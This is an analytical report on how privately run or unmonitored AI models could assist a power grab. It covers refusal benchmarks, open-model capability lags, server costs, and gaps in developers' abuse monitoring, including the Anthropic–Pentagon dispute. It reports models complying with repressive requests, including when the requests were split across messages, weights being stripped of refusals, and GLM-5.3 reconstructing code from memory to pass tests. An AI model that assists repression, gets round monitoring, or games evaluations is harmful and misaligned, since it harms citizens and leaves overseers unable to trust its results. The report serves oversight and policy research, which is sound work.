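| New weapons | Beating the other side's defences | Opponents can work on countermeasures |
| Strategy against an opponent who also uses AI | A plan the opponent has not prepared for | The opponent can ask what a plotter might do |

To replace human labour, a model only has to be good enough for the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faction in government wants to sort 50,000 officials by how likely they are to resist it. At 20 personnel files a day each, 50 clerks would need about ten weeks, and all of them would have a fair idea of what the list was for. A couple of technicians could do the same job with a model that reads files as well as an average clerk. The list would be just as useful if a company released a model twice as good a month later, and the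 supreme court could not undo the sorting by downloading the same model.

The required level can also be quite low. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 officials would resist, and the model flags 80% of them but also 5% of the rest. It finds 800 resisters, misses 200, and flags 2,450 people who would have gone along, so about three quarters of the people it flags are mistakes. A personnel office that had to justify each decision would reject the tool, but plotters who only want every doubtful official locked out of the building for a week might be satisfied.

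Mistakes do cause the plotters some trouble. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, published by the *Journal of Democracy*, describes a tradeoff that rulers face with any such system. If it flags people readily, the ruler punishes harmless people and provokes a backlash, but if it flags them cautiously, it misses real threats. The article's main example is China, where it finds cycles of tightening and sudden loosening. In the invented ministry, the mistakes would turn 2,450 officials who had not opposed the new leaders against them.

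No fixed level of capability is enough for work that depends on an advantage over the defender. If an election commission uses a model to find and repair flaws in its software, an attacker who later uses the same model finds nothing. Forethought's scenario for a coup by hacking assumes an attacker with far stronger cyber capabilities than everyone else, who seizes or disables many autonomous military systems at once. A public model can't provide that lead. It could still be enough against a neglected target, such as a district court with ten-year-old software, because the attacker only needs a lead over the actual defender, who may have no AI at all.

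Some jobs fall between the two. Forethought mentions that AI could search for legal weak points in constitutional safeguards, which would help an elected leader who wants to dismantle them gradually. Finding gaps in the rules on emergency powers takes competent close reading, but opposition lawyers can search for the same gaps, and a legislature that acts in time can close them. Replacing soldiers is labour-replacing work that requires a fixed level of capability, but that level is far too high for any downloadable model.

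The difference also affects how long the danger lasts. A lead in hacking or weapons design fades as rivals catch up, unless the leader keeps improving. But once a public model is good enough to sort personnel files, anyone who has kept a copy can go on using it for that.

### What no model supplies

A model can take less than a minute to draft a decree dismissing the supreme court, but the decree has no effect unless it comes from somebody whose signature officials recognise and the guards at the court then turn the judges away. Legal authority matters even to people who are breaking the law, because most of the officials they depend on will ask whether an order came through the proper channel.

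Lack of data is a similar obstacle for anyone outside the state. The surveillance platform in Mali was powerful because the intelligence service could draw on the telephone operators' records and the national biometric registry. Someone running the same software and models from a private flat would have had little to analyse apart from social media.

Using force still takes people. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where these could prevent other forces from intervening, but a few battalions still means a thousand or more armed people, and someone has to persuade or deceive them. Physically controlling a broadcaster, an airport or a telephone exchange also takes people who must be persuaded or deceived. In Forethought's longer-term scenarios, autonomous weapons and robots fill these roles, which is why Forethought insists on rules for military AI.

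Officials and citizens also have to accept the new rulers, or at least not obstruct them. According to Forethought, mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Each officer's decision depends partly on what they expect the others to do. A private model could produce large amounts of propaganda that makes the plotters look as if they have already won, which could change those expectations. But officers would also be hearing by phone from colleagues they know, and the propaganda would have to compete with those calls. A leader already in office has legal authority, data and command of the police, and a model adds to these powers, while an outsider has to acquire them first.

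### Do open-weight models refuse to help?

Several research groups have tested whether models, including open-weight ones, refuse requests that serve political repression or a concentration of power. Results vary widely between models. The tests mostly measure whether a model will help with a single task, not how useful its help would be.

The most closely related test is *The Dictatorship Eval*, by the political scientist Andrew Hall. In March 2026 he gave five models, one of them open-weight, 138 scenarios based on historical authoritarian methods, such as building a mass surveillance system and planting disinformation. The scenarios had six levels of difficulty, from blunt requests to ordinary programming tasks in software plainly built for repression. Other language models scored the answers from 1 to 5, and Hall counted 4 or more as resistance.

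Claude and ChatGPT resisted every blunt request. DeepSeek V3.2, the open-weight model, complied with nearly 80% of them, and with all of them when they were spread over several messages. In one case it designed a "Civic Responsibility Score" that rewarded citizens for sharing government content and penalised them for joining unauthorised protests. But all five models almost always complied when asked to fix or extend repressive software. GPT-5.4, for example, repaired a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. The closed models' advantage in refusing was therefore largest on the requests that a careful plotter would be least likely to make. Hall had not yet checked the automated scores against human judgement.

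A later version of the test covers 20 models and has nine levels and 103 scenarios, which Hall keeps private. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* reproduces its leaderboard as it stood on 20 July 2026. Among the models with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3 resisted 90.3% of the requests, just behind the overall leader, Claude Fable 5, at 91.3%. Z.AI's GLM 5.2 resisted 46.6%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 11.7% and DeepSeek V3.2 only 1%. The article gives 0% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but also claims that this model refused every direct request, so at least one of those claims is wrong. These figures are second-hand, so small differences between them mean little.

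The gap between 90% and 1% shows that how much a model refuses depends on the developer's training, not on whether the weights are published. Someone planning a power grab can therefore get a compliant and fairly capable model without altering it. Some of the high scores may be inflated. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reported that Anthropic now uses the test both to train and to evaluate Claude, so Claude's results are a less independent measure of how it would handle a new kind of request.

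*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) covers less obvious cases than blunt requests for repression. In each of its 576 requests, somebody wants more power or wants another party to have less. The researchers sent the requests to 24 models, 12 American and 12 Chinese, including the downloadable DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Google's Gemma 4. In one request, a recent graduate asks how to become the sole official in charge of access to the country's largest open research archive. Until now, decisions about access have needed a vote of all the archive's contributors. None of the requests mentions a method, legal or illegal.

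On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests in which nobody else lost power, 14.5% of those in which another party lost power but the user gained nothing, and 23.6% of those in which the user took power from someone. This last group covers much more than illegitimate seizures of political power, since it includes taking a colleague's job. The refusal rate for this group rose from 13.8% when one person lost power to 41.3% when a whole society did, so the models gave at least some help with most requests to take power from an entire population. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 11.8% of all the power-related requests. Martorell and colleagues ran every model with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and an early check on eight models suggested that reasoning lowers refusals further.

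They found no clear effect of the developer's country on how often models refused. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes in 17 open and closed models, similarly found that models from authoritarian countries did not give more authoritarian answers than the others. But it measures the views that models express, and a model that expresses democratic views can still write propaganda.

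Propaganda is probably the easiest of these tasks to get help with. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models from eight providers using more than 2,100 real information operations linked to authoritarian states. Most could be co-opted at least some of the time. Some invented details that made the result more harmful than the original claim, while others complied but toned it down, so an operator who needs a particular message would have to check the output of both. *SocialHarmBench* (2025), which has 585 prompts on political harms in 34 countries, found open-weight models highly vulnerable. Attacks on Mistral-7B, a small, old model, succeeded in up to 97% or 98% of cases in areas such as propaganda and the rewriting of history.

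Refusals can also hinder people resisting a power grab. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful activism, changing only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of the requests about China and 24.0% of those about a foreign democracy. Kimi, for instance, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user to official channels. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, together refused 36.8% of the requests about China and 22.2% of those about a foreign country.

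Liu and colleagues could not separate restrictions in the weights from filters that a provider adds, so a private copy of a Chinese model may refuse less often than these figures imply. If the restrictions are in the weights, a government and a protest group could download the same model, and it might draft the government's notices but refuse to help the group organise a march.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that open-weight models modified this way have almost no safeguards. A government or a well-funded group could therefore use even Kimi K3, whose refusals are among the strongest in Hall's test, for tasks it was trained to refuse. The protest group could do the same to get help with its march if it had someone with the skills and could afford the hardware.

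## How capable and how costly are the models one can run privately?

The best open-weight models are roughly two to eight months behind the best publicly available closed models, depending on what testers measure and when. One server costing around half a million dollars could probably run one of these open-weight models fast enough for a hundred AI agents, which are copies of the model that work through tasks in many steps using tools such as a browser or a database. A ministry and many private groups can easily afford that. So for most of the office work in a power grab, when an open-weight model becomes good enough matters more than how much it costs to run.

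### Measuring the lag

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. The research organisation Epoch AI measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and measured the time since the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with Epoch's earlier estimate of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

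The "not significantly better" standard is lenient toward open-weight models. Because every score is uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher central score, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025. On central scores, Kimi was at least five months behind at release. But their plausible ranges overlapped, at 148 to 159 for Kimi and 151 to 161 for Gemini, so the lenient rule could treat them as equals.

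The size of the score gap also favours the longer estimate of six months. The leading score on Epoch's index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so a four-month lag should produce a gap of about 5 points. Epoch measured an average gap of 8 points, with a plausible range of 7 to 11, and 8 points is a little over six months of progress. Six months is therefore the better estimate of how long an open-weight model takes to equal a closed model's score. Four months is how long it takes until the two are hard to tell apart statistically.

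*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older. AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in the attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than another seven-month-old Claude model that had not been among the leaders at hacking. AISI's internal tests of models from 2025 had found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by six to ten months.

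AISI warns that its results can't be extended to other abilities, so they don't directly show how well GLM-5.2 would draft a decree or sort personnel files. It also warns that the narrower gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

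The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from which models answered which questions correctly. On this scale, V4 Pro scored 800 in April 2026, about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times V4 Pro's, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solved half the time.

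CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, a closed model six months older, and its hacking ability on par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older than GLM-5.2. The four-month gap in hacking ability agrees with AISI's result on short tasks.

Later measurements, up to December 2026, fall within the same range. Using Epoch's separate index for hacking, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the 32-step network attack. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models.

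The newest general comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026), uses the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is designed for comparing models over time. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score on 1 September. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

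| Who measured | Open-weight model | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available each day | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 if the open-weight model must score higher |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, software, science, reasoning and mathematics | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks; long simulated attacks | 4 months; almost 7 months |
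| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability; hacking | 6 months; 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General progress index | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General progress index | 6 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, and they can train towards public ones. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind. CAISI used some tests that DeepSeek couldn't have prepared for, including one in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, where V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the same private test. Epoch AI acknowledges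 that its own estimate of the lag may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

A model may also have memorised the answers. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular, which planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so memorisation doesn't necessarily change the gap between open and closed models. But either kind could do worse on a ministry's own files, which were never in its training data.

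The gap between open and closed models is usually wider on long tasks than on short ones. A model that makes a small mistake in one step out of twenty may answer exam questions well and still get stuck halfway through a network attack. Software that divides up the work can hide this weakness. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports results released on 23 November by the security firm A Security, which ran different models in its own four-agent system and gave each the same 100 leads. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, and none of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI did better than GLM-5.3. The test didn't include Anthropic's models, and part of the planning was already done in the leads. Still, it shows that the average lag can disappear on a narrow job with good supporting software.

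The lag also depends on when it is measured. A lag calculated on the day of a release is the shortest it will be until the next one, whereas Epoch's average includes the weeks in between. Someone who downloads a model in November and uses only that model for a year will be about fourteen months behind by the end if closed models keep improving.

### Models that are not on sale

All these lags count from a closed model's release, but AI companies use new models internally before then, as Forethought pointed out. Suppose a company uses a model for three months before release and open-weight models take another six to match it. A plotter with a downloaded model would then be nine months behind the company's own staff. If the company never releases the model, outsiders may not know how far behind they are. Epoch AI gives this as a second reason why its four-month estimate may be too low.

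Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had only a restricted release, gives some idea of the size of this extra gap. CAISI compared it with GLM-5.2 and two publicly available closed models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, after switching off the closed models' external filters so they would not lower the scores. On a benchmark for turning known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, the better of the two public closed models 41%, and Mythos Preview 57%. On another hacking benchmark GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview, and on school mathematics contests all four scored between about 95% and 100%. Mythos Preview was therefore further ahead on the most difficult attack work, but not on questions that every good model can answer.

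For drafting and translation, the withheld models probably make little difference. They matter mainly for advantage-dependent work, such as hacking a well-defended network.

### From a lag to a date

A private group can do work that needs only a fixed level of ability once open-weight models reach that level, some months after closed models do. If the first adequate closed model appeared in December 2025 and open-weight models lag by six months, the group could do the work from about June 2026, plus the time needed to buy and set up the machines. This doesn't apply to work that depends on having a better model than one's opponents, because by the time the plotters have their model, the opponents have had a better closed one for months.

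The research firm RedMonk made a similar estimate for business use. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on its analysis, RedMonk regards the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as one possible marker of when AI became good enough for practical work. It thinks open-weight models reached that level in April 2026, or July at the latest. That lag of five to eight months is close to the measured ones, but it is based on RedMonk's judgement rather than a test.

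The lag in months is a poor guide to whether a private model is useful. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the leading closed models at its release in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. The gap between open and closed models had barely changed, but both had become much better.

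The benchmarks measure coding, science, mathematics and hacking, not tasks like sorting officials by loyalty, so nobody can say exactly when privately run models become capable of most of the tasks in a power grab. They can probably do the simpler ones now. The surveillance platform in Mali, for example, already runs on local models. But Kimi K3 completed an average of only 17 of 32 steps in a network without defenders, which suggests that agents working for days would need people to check on them and restart them, and those people would know what the agents were doing.

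How soon a private group reaches the required level also depends on its hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models' performance within a year. Someone with one desktop computer can therefore expect a lag of up to a year, while a ministry with a server room can run larger models with shorter lags.

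### What could change the lag

Fewer open releases would lengthen the lag between closed and open models. Meta used to publish the weights of its Llama models but did not publish those of Muse Spark, its 2026 model. @IT reports RedMonk's finding that developers generally take longer to publish weights after announcing a model, and that their reasons have shifted from safety checks towards commercial ones. Some developers have also tightened their licences, which can inconvenience businesses but would hardly hinder somebody planning a coup.

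Developers also need chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Z.ai reportedly delayed releases because it had lost access to rented computing power, and the Chinese models' lag of three to six months could grow to as much as nine. That estimate combines several trends and is more a warning than a measurement. The article also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on another Artificial Analysis index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed that index, so some of the difference may come from the new tests.

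Training on a closed model's outputs, known as distillation, shortens the lag. A developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to produce similar ones, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Tom's Hardware describes distillation as the widely assumed explanation for the rapid progress of Chinese labs, though several of the labs deny it. It also reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, and that companies increasingly hide a model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially valuable to copy. A company that withholds its best model from sale also denies competitors the outputs they would have used to catch up.

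Fear of distillation is also one reason leading American companies don't publish the weights of even their older models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The think tank proposes exempting companies from some antitrust rules if they regularly release capable open-weight models. If that worked, it would probably shorten open models' lag behind closed ones.

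A longer lag would delay only what future models make possible, because the copies that people have already downloaded would go on working.

### What it takes to run one

A model's size determines how much memory it needs. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Amazon Ergo's label in Raschka's catalogue indicates 1.1 trillion, with about 55 billion active for any one token. Such a model needs enough memory for all its parameters but uses only a small part of them for each token, so it runs faster than its size suggests.

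Storing each parameter in one byte is a common compromise between quality and memory. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 this way and checked that the compression didn't noticeably harm its results. At one byte per parameter, Ergo takes up 1.1 terabytes and Kimi K3 2.8, plus some more for each conversation in progress. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, one of the types CAISI rented, has about 2.3 terabytes of fast memory. Ergo fits on one such server, while Kimi K3 needs two or stronger compression. A ministry can connect two servers, but an ordinary office can't realistically run Kimi K3, which @IT considers too large to run locally. A high-end graphics card can hold Alibaba's smallest version of Qwen 3.8-Max, which has 27 billion parameters and needs about 27 gigabytes, or half that with stronger compression.

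The number of machines then depends on how much text the agents produce:

machines needed = agents working at once × tokens per second per agent ÷ tokens per second per machine

A server's speed varies with the model, the software and the length of the documents, so the following estimates assume round numbers. Each agent generates 20 tokens a second continuously. Each eight-chip server generates 2,000 tokens a second across all its agents, costs $500,000, lasts four years, and uses 20 kilowatts including cooling. Electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and an engineer costs $150,000 a year.

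A hundred agents need 100 × 20 = 2,000 tokens a second, which is one server. Ten thousand need 200,000, which is 100 servers.

The hosted alternative is a provider that charges what DeepSeek charged for V4 Pro in spring 2026, which CAISI lists as $3.48 per million tokens written and $1.74 per million new tokens read. 100 agents would write about 63 billion tokens a year. If they also read two new tokens for every one they write, the cost is about $7 per million tokens written, including the reading.

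| | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 1 | 100 |
| Purchase price | $0.5 million | $50 million |
| Purchase price per year over four years | $125,000 | $12.5 million |
| Electricity per year | $17,500 | $1.75 million |
| Engineers | 3, costing $450,000 a year | 15, costing $2.25 million a year |
| Private total per year | About $590,000 | About $16.5 million |
| Hosted bill per year | About $440,000 | About $44 million |

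With 100 agents, the private option is more expensive, and most of the cost is salaries. With 10,000, it is much cheaper, even if networking, storage and a cooled building add 50% to the purchase price and bring the total to about $23 million a year. But this holds only if the machines are always busy. If the agents work eight hours a day, the hosted bill falls by two thirds, to under $15 million, while most of the private costs stay the same.

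These figures depend most on the assumed speed, which can be roughly checked against DeepSeek's price. A company that sold only written tokens at $3.48 per million would need each server to write about 1,300 a second to cover its purchase and electricity, and fewer if customers also paid for reading. Manhattan Institute notes that competition between companies hosting the same open-weight model pushes prices towards the cost of computing, so 2,000 tokens a second looks plausible for an expert team, unless DeepSeek was selling at a loss. A less experienced team might manage only 500, and would need four servers ($2 million) for 100 agents or 400 servers ($200 million) for 10,000. Even $200 million is affordable for many governments, though beyond most private groups.

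Closed models cost more per token than hosted open-weight ones. AISI calculated that a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's figure is probably so low because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and DeepSeek charges less than 1% of its normal reading price for repeated text. The sums above leave out repeated text for the same reason. But cheaper tokens don't always make a task cheaper. CAISI found that V4-Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more per task than GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability, depending on the benchmark.

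### How many agents a plotter would need

A hundred agents at these speeds would write about 170 million tokens a day, roughly the length of 1,300 novels. Much of that would be reasoning that nobody reads, but the total would still be far more than most office work needs.

The invented faction that wanted to sort 50,000 officials would have needed 50 clerks for ten weeks. If a model read 5,000 tokens per file and wrote 500, it would read 250 million tokens and write 25 million in total, which would cost about $520 at DeepSeek's hosted price. One private server could write the results in about three and a half hours, plus the time to read the files. Scanning paper files and finding someone to hand them over would take much longer.

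Ten thousand agents make sense for continuous work on a national scale, such as following the posts and messages of millions of people, and for searching large amounts of software for weaknesses, although there the other side's defences matter too. Individual hacking results can still be cheap. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks for about $1,000 each from Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

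### Staff, power and paperwork

Running a large model well takes some expertise. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics without the developer's recommended instructions, the scores were 5% to 10% lower. CAISI also had to reproduce some of the developer's published results to check that it had set the model up properly. A small team inside a ministry could make similar mistakes without noticing, and get a weaker model than the lag suggests. The engineers could also become witnesses, because whoever maintains the server can probably find out what the agents are reading.

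One server leaves few traces that outsiders can see. It uses about as much electricity as a small office building and fits in a ministry's existing server room. The purchase may appear in a public tender or a supplier's records, but a government can include it in a larger order, and many governments have good reasons to want a server. If a ministry already runs an official AI assistant on its own machines, outsiders can't infer a second use from the purchase, and the plotters need only an administrator's login.

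A hundred servers are harder to hide because they contain 800 advanced chips and need about two megawatts of power, a grid connection, cooling and a suitable building. Suppliers, electricity companies, builders and customs officials would have records, and neighbours might notice the cooling equipment. None of this would show whether the machines are used by a tax office or a secret police force. A private group would find the purchase harder to explain than a ministry would, unless it already owned a data centre.

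Renting cloud machines avoids the delay and most of the visible paperwork of buying hardware, but the rental company keeps billing records and can close the account. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented machines, which any customer with a credit card and some technical skill could do.

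## When does a closed model also run out of its developer's sight?

A developer can also lose sight of how people use its closed model if it agrees to keep no records, if a government runs the model on its own network, or if the user is one of the developer's own leaders. These arrangements exist for ordinary reasons, but a minister, a general or the head of an AI company can use one of them to get a better model than anyone can download, sometimes with no more outside monitoring than on a private server.

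### Customers with secrets to keep

OpenAI usually keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, but it leaves some business customers' prompts and answers out of them under two arrangements. With Modified Abuse Monitoring, features such as saved conversations can still store text. Zero Data Retention also switches off optional storage in OpenAI's two main text services. Businesses must ask the sales team whether they qualify, get OpenAI's approval, and make sure that their own users follow OpenAI's rules. Ordinary ChatGPT subscribers can't get either arrangement.

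A lone plotter is therefore unlikely to get an exemption, but a government department has a good case for one. A justice ministry could truthfully tell OpenAI that it handles sealed court files and can't let a foreign company store them. If OpenAI agreed, the exemption would also cover the decrees that the minister's private office drafts on the same account.

Zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for staff to examine. It can also end zero retention for a particular customer's use of a particular model if it needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", and staff may then read whatever its classifiers flag. OpenAI promises written notice before it does this, which is fair to a customer such as a hospital but also gives a customer with something to hide the chance to stop before its data is retained.

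In August 2026 OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a way to look for patterns across requests without reading them. Its terms now list this as an option. Automated systems compare related interactions, which stay on the customer's machines or are stored on OpenAI's with encryption that only the customer can unlock. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI executive gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. When the systems find such a pattern, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert, and the customer receives the details.

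This restores some of the cross-session detection that zero retention removes. However, like Anthropic's plan to leave stored text with the customer, it is weak when the customer's own leaders are misusing the model. OpenAI could close their account, but its staff wouldn't know enough to tell a court or a newspaper what the leaders had been doing. It is also hard for the software to detect a pattern of misuse when each request looks like a ministry's normal paperwork.

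Competition makes it harder for any company to insist on seeing more of what its customers do. In an August 2026 risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic acknowledged that compulsory 30-day retention for its most capable models could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI announced its more private alternative about a week later. Most customers who prefer such a service have legitimate reasons, but a provider that wants their business has to offer the same privacy to the few whose reasons are not legitimate.

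Customers who use a closed model through a cloud company are monitored by that company instead of the developer, and they can sometimes get an exemption from this monitoring too. Under terms that Microsoft published in 2025, customers who met additional eligibility criteria could apply to change its abuse monitoring if they handled highly sensitive data, or if they didn't want Microsoft to store and review their prompts or had no right to allow it. Because the developer can't see these prompts, a customer whose application succeeds may have the only readable record. Microsoft can still suspend the account, but it normally lets the customer explain or fix the problem first unless the case is severe or recurring.

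### A closed model on a government network

The clearest account of a closed model beyond its developer's reach comes from a lawsuit, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, has used a special version called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. Anthropic sued the department in 2026, and the federal court for the Northern District of California set out the facts that neither side disputed.

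Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the department or one of its main contractors, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A limited monitor scores prompts for risk, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed work that its commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called this policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

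Anthropic had a reason to stress how little it could see, because the Pentagon had accused it of being able to disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the government dropped that accusation in the California case and, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), in a parallel case in Washington. Agreement between a supplier and a hostile customer is much stronger evidence than a company's description of its own product.

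The two remaining safeguards are whatever refusals Anthropic trained into Claude Gov and Anthropic's ability to withhold the next version. Anthropic can't patch a deployed model as it would ordinary software, so any change requires a new model, which cloud companies and the department test before approving. The risk scores could also help, because an inspector general or a congressional committee with the right clearances could ask for them. In a power grab from the top, though, the officials holding the scores might work for the plotters.

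A developer can also relax a model's refusals for a government customer. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners so that it could use the model in a way suited to its work. That was reasonable, because the agency has to study dangerous diseases. But an official with bad intentions could present a refusal as the same kind of technical fault, and if the prompts were secret, the developer would have little except the customer's account to judge by.

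### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, which would also apply to Google and xAI. On 24 February he told Anthropic's leaders that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

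At 3:47 p.m. that day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The talks continued anyway. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter of designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "we are very close here".

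The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and their officials, not a company, should decide how the armed forces use their tools. Michael said that Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time for permission to make an exception, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". The surveillance argument matters most for a seizure of power from within, because a lawful-use clause permits anything the law doesn't yet prohibit, and a leader in office may be able to change the law.

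The courts split over the government's actions against Anthropic. On 27 August the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It set aside a designation made under a law about sabotage by an "adversary" and, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a separate designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation even without bad intent, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026)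 explains.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she objected that an American company which openly builds safety limits into its products would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being treated as a national security threat.

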